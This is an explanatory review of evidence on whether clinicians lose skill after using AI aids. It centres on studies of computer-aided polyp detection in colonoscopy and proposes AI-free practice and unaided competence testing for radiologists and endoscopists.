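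In the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues, neither the less experienced endoscopists nor the six experienced ones showed a significant lasting change. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using CADe, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after it was removed. Three of them did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
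|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Records from before and after CADe arrived | Rooms with and without CADe over three years | Before, during and after CADe |
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, six of them experienced |
| Still using CADe on other patients when tested unaided | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure | ADR | Trend in ADR | Polyps of at least 5 mm |
| Unassisted result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline, and strong detectors improved | No significant change |
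| Comparison group that never used CADe | None | None | None |

The Norwegian and Polish results may not conflict. For the experienced Norwegians, the 95% confidence interval for the change (odds ratio 0.76 to 1.12) includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a fall nearly as large as Poland's remains possible. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in finding those.

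### Did AI cause the Polish decline?

On days when the Polish endoscopists had CADe, their ADR was 25.3% (186 of 734), which was also below the earlier unassisted rate. This gap could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02), but it is still surprising because the same device raised the ADR by about a fifth in an earlier randomised trial. If the endoscopists had become worse only at working without it, and their patients had been similar throughout, the rate on AI days should have been about 34%.

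Something therefore probably lowered detection on days with and without AI. If it had reduced the unassisted rate to 22.4% and CADe had then provided its usual benefit, the rate on AI days would have been about 27%, close to the observed 25.3%.

The cause may have been a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas. Patients in the later unassisted group were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62), which would lower the ADR, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers' adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a critique of the study, concludes that differences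 between the patients probably still affected the result.

Heavier workload is another possible cause, because the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before CADe to 1,382 after it. But these counts include only diagnostic procedures, and screening had stopped, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less. A busy day also doesn't always reduce detection. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a Montreal study of 1,700 colonoscopies, found an unassisted ADR of 39.4% for an endoscopist's first three procedures of the day and 40.9% for later ones. The Polish records did not include withdrawal time, the minutes spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out, so nobody can tell whether the endoscopists were hurrying.

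AI could also have lowered detection both on days when it was used and on days when it was not. CADe can mark only what the camera shows, so an endoscopist who has come to expect help and inspects the bowel less thoroughly will find fewer adenomas whether the software is on or off. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which clinicians become less motivated, focused and responsible. Their endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI caused the decline, it more plausibly did so by changing their habits than by reducing their knowledge.

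The decline also depended heavily on a few people. If male and female endoscopists, as groups, had each kept their earlier ADR, they would have found an adenoma in about 40 more of the later patients. The five female endoscopists, whose combined ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, accounted for about 26 of those 40. Five endoscopists are too few to draw much of a conclusion about women in general, but a change in a few people's work or patients could have greatly affected the total.

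The centres with the highest initial rates later had the largest falls. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain part of that pattern. It is a weaker explanation for the decline at all four centres, unless rates before CADe happened to be unusually high at most of them.

The 25.3% rate is therefore evidence for a cause that affected all colonoscopies in the later period, which could have been a change in patients or less careful inspection. To tell which, researchers would have needed records of withdrawal time and data from similar centres that did not introduce CADe.

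It is also unknown whether any lost ability came back. The Polish study ended in March 2022, while CADe was still in use. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the software is gone, which would fit both their results and the Polish ones. But they did not test their endoscopists unaided during the months of CADe use, so they can't show that anyone got worse and then recovered.

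If AI did cause the decline, trials may have overestimated its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a comparison limited to the later period would show computer-aided detection (CADe) raising the adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 22.4% to 25.3%, although the same endoscopists had achieved 28.4% before CADe was introduced. Zhou replies that whether this affected other trials depends on whether their endoscopists had already been using AI.

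### Radiology, heart scans and accounting

Outside colonoscopy, most experiments have measured what clinicians do while AI is on or expected, and few have tested their unaided ability after months of use. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which people's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy video when computer-aided detection was on, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. The breast screening readers who missed more cancers when the software hadn't marked them may also have searched less. Searching less gives clinicians less practice, which might weaken their skill, but they might also search normally again as soon as the software is off.

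Professional bodies in other fields have the same concern. The British Society of Echocardiography's *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* warns that people who perform heart ultrasound may make more errors if they no longer have to take an active part in the analysis. This is a possible risk rather than a measured loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* presents the Polish study as the only direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after being exposed to it, but the Japanese and Norwegian results had already appeared when its author searched the literature in July and August 2026.

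The clearest example of long-term skill loss comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had used the software continuously, whereas the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their procedures unaided.

### Do trainees who start with AI fail to learn?

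Trainees may never acquire a skill if AI does the task for them, because they learn by attempting it many times and being corrected. This is called never-skilling. According to *AI In Dental Education*, a student who can interpret dental X-rays only with AI may be never-skilled, but one who is bad at writing prompts is not. The commentary places most of the responsibility on training programmes that let never-skilled students advance.

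There is still little direct evidence that this happens to clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that CADe increased detection while endoscopists were using it. The review calls their unaided performance after training the priority question for future research. In Norway, even the less experienced endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so their results don't show what happens to people who learn with CADe from their first procedure.

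A programming experiment gives the argument some support. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, according to Lenharo, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with an especially large gap on questions about finding errors in code. Finding errors is also the ability a supervisor of AI needs most. But the quiz followed a single task, whereas medical trainees usually get years of practice and supervision.

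Clinicians can also learn from AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a study in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught face to face by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The review says this "demonstrates" that an AI aid can approach expert teaching, but 12 people in three groups are too few to support that conclusion.

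These results are compatible if the effect depends on how trainees use the AI. A resident who classifies an image and then compares her answer with the software's gets practice and feedback that she would miss by copying the software's answer. This explanation is an inference. To test it well, researchers could randomly assign beginners to work without AI, with AI from the start, or with AI only after recording their own answer, and then give all three groups the same test without AI at the end of training and again a year later.

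*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI will augment doctors' abilities, but it acknowledges the concern that early-career physicians may not acquire essential skills.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

Clinicians need skills to do the work when the AI tool is unavailable and skills to notice when it is wrong. How much these two sets of skills overlap depends on the task.

| Task the AI helps with | Needed when the tool is unavailable | Needed to catch its errors |
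|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps | Searching the whole bowel | The same |
| Prioritising scans that may show a clot | Reading the scans and judging which are urgent | Reading unflagged scans as carefully as flagged ones |
| Warning of sepsis | Recognising a deteriorating patient | Noticing that a score doesn't fit the patient |
| Drafting a note of a consultation | Writing the note | Remembering what the patient said and knowing what matters |

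For the first three tasks, doing the work and checking the tool's output take almost the same skills, so losing them would harm patients whether the tool worked or not. But a doctor who became slower at writing notes could still be good at spotting a symptom the software had invented.

Skills for supervising the AI may matter more than skills for working without it, because clinicians use them whenever the AI is running. Suppose a hospital does 5,000 colonoscopies a year and its CADe is unavailable for 2% of them. If the unaided ADR has fallen by six percentage points, clinicians will miss adenomas in six more patients a year during the outages. If less careful searching also lowers the ADR by one point in the 4,900 procedures with CADe, they will miss adenomas in another 49 patients.

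During an outage, a department can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is running, but it can't postpone reading the scan of a patient who may have a clot in the lung. Hospitals should therefore prioritize the unaided skills that clinicians would need within minutes, and those that nobody else on site has.

Not every clinician has to keep every backup skill. A hospital could have a few experts maintain a rarely needed skill, if someone can reach them in time. Clinicians can also let some skills lapse once a technology handles most of its own failures, as one surgeon said of laparoscopy. To supervise an AI, though, each clinician who accepts its output needs enough skill to check it, unless an independent system does.

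### Scheduled practice without AI

One way to keep a skill is to turn the AI off on some days. In colonoscopy, the loss to patients depends on how much the AI helps. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 36.7% without it. If a department with the same benefit turned CADe off for 200 of every 1,000 colonoscopies, about 16 fewer patients would have an adenoma found. To make up for this, practising without CADe would have to keep the ADR in the other 800 about two percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, not counting any benefit during outages.

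Clinicians can practise without the AI with little loss to patients when it adds little to their performance. In a three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital, the ADR was 40.1% with CADe and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using CADe. In the Montreal study, the ADR with CADe was 49.9% for the first three procedures of the day but 39.9% for later ones, about the same as without CADe. If other hospitals confirmed this pattern, endoscopists could practise unaided late in the day with little effect on detection.

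It is less clear that AI-free days protect skill. The Polish endoscopists did 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%) without CADe. If AI caused their decline, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. At the Japanese centre, half the rooms also had no CADe, and performance didn't decline. Neither study compared different amounts of AI-free work, so they can't show whether it helped. They also can't show what happens to endoscopists who use AI for every patient.

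Working without AI may not be enough if the endoscopist never learns what she missed. A department could instead schedule a small number of unaided procedures with an observer, or have her search recorded videos with known growths and then show her the ones she overlooked. Recorded cases don't put any patient at a disadvantage, but they don't let her practice handling the scope to bring hidden parts of the bowel into view.

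Radiologists can practise on every scan by reading it before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* combined studies of lung nodule detection and found that adding the software's marks after an initial reading took an average of 78 seconds longer per case than reading without AI. Showing the marks from the start took about 11 seconds less than reading without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the averages are right, a radiologist who reads 40 such scans a day would spend about an hour more by reading first than by seeing the marks from the start. The review argues that reading first preserves her diagnostic skills, but the reading times don't show whether it does.

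No method has yet been shown to prevent deskilling. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling". Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists would work under different conditions in random order. A trial of AI-free practice could randomly assign some centres to use CADe for every patient and others to turn it off one day a week. The researchers would test endoscopists without CADe at the start and after six and 12 months, then remove CADe from all the centres and test again to see whether any lost skill returned.

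### Testing clinicians without AI

Testing clinicians without the AI would show whether a hospital has a skill problem before it gives up the AI's benefits to fix one. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes audits of unassisted competence but presents them as an idea that needs prospective validation. Such audits aren't yet routine in radiology training either. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* found that training programmes in AI rarely include objective tests of competence or follow participants over time.

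The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is too imprecise for testing individuals. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after. A large department might collect enough in a year, but it would have to adjust for changes in its patients and leave the AI off for hundreds of them.

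A radiology department can keep differences between patients from affecting comparisons by asking radiologists to reread the same old scans. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* used this repeated-measures design with 980 chest CT scans that three senior radiologists had first read before AI arrived. For regular testing, a department would need scans with reliable answers, divided into several sets of similar difficulty so that radiologists couldn't do better just by remembering them.

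Even these tests take a long time to produce precise results. If a radiologist detects the abnormality in 32 of 40 abnormal scans, her sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 91%. The test also needs normal scans, so that she can't assume each one is abnormal. With 40 of those added, at five minutes a scan, it takes almost seven hours. It could reveal a serious loss of skill but would often miss a small one. Pooling the results of ten radiologists would give the department a much better estimate, and each of them could read fewer scans.

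A poor result can also have causes other than AI use. Before blaming the AI, a department should compare the radiologist's score with one from before she began using it, or with the scores of colleagues who use it less. It should therefore test radiologists before installing a new tool, while a baseline is still easy to get.

The result could affect whether trainees qualify. *Radiology AI training and assessment* leaves open whether residents should have AI from the start and whether specialist examinations should change because of it. An examination could have one part without AI, to test whether candidates could work during an outage, and another with AI output that is sometimes wrong, to test whether they accept its mistakes. A trainee who passed one part might still fail the other.
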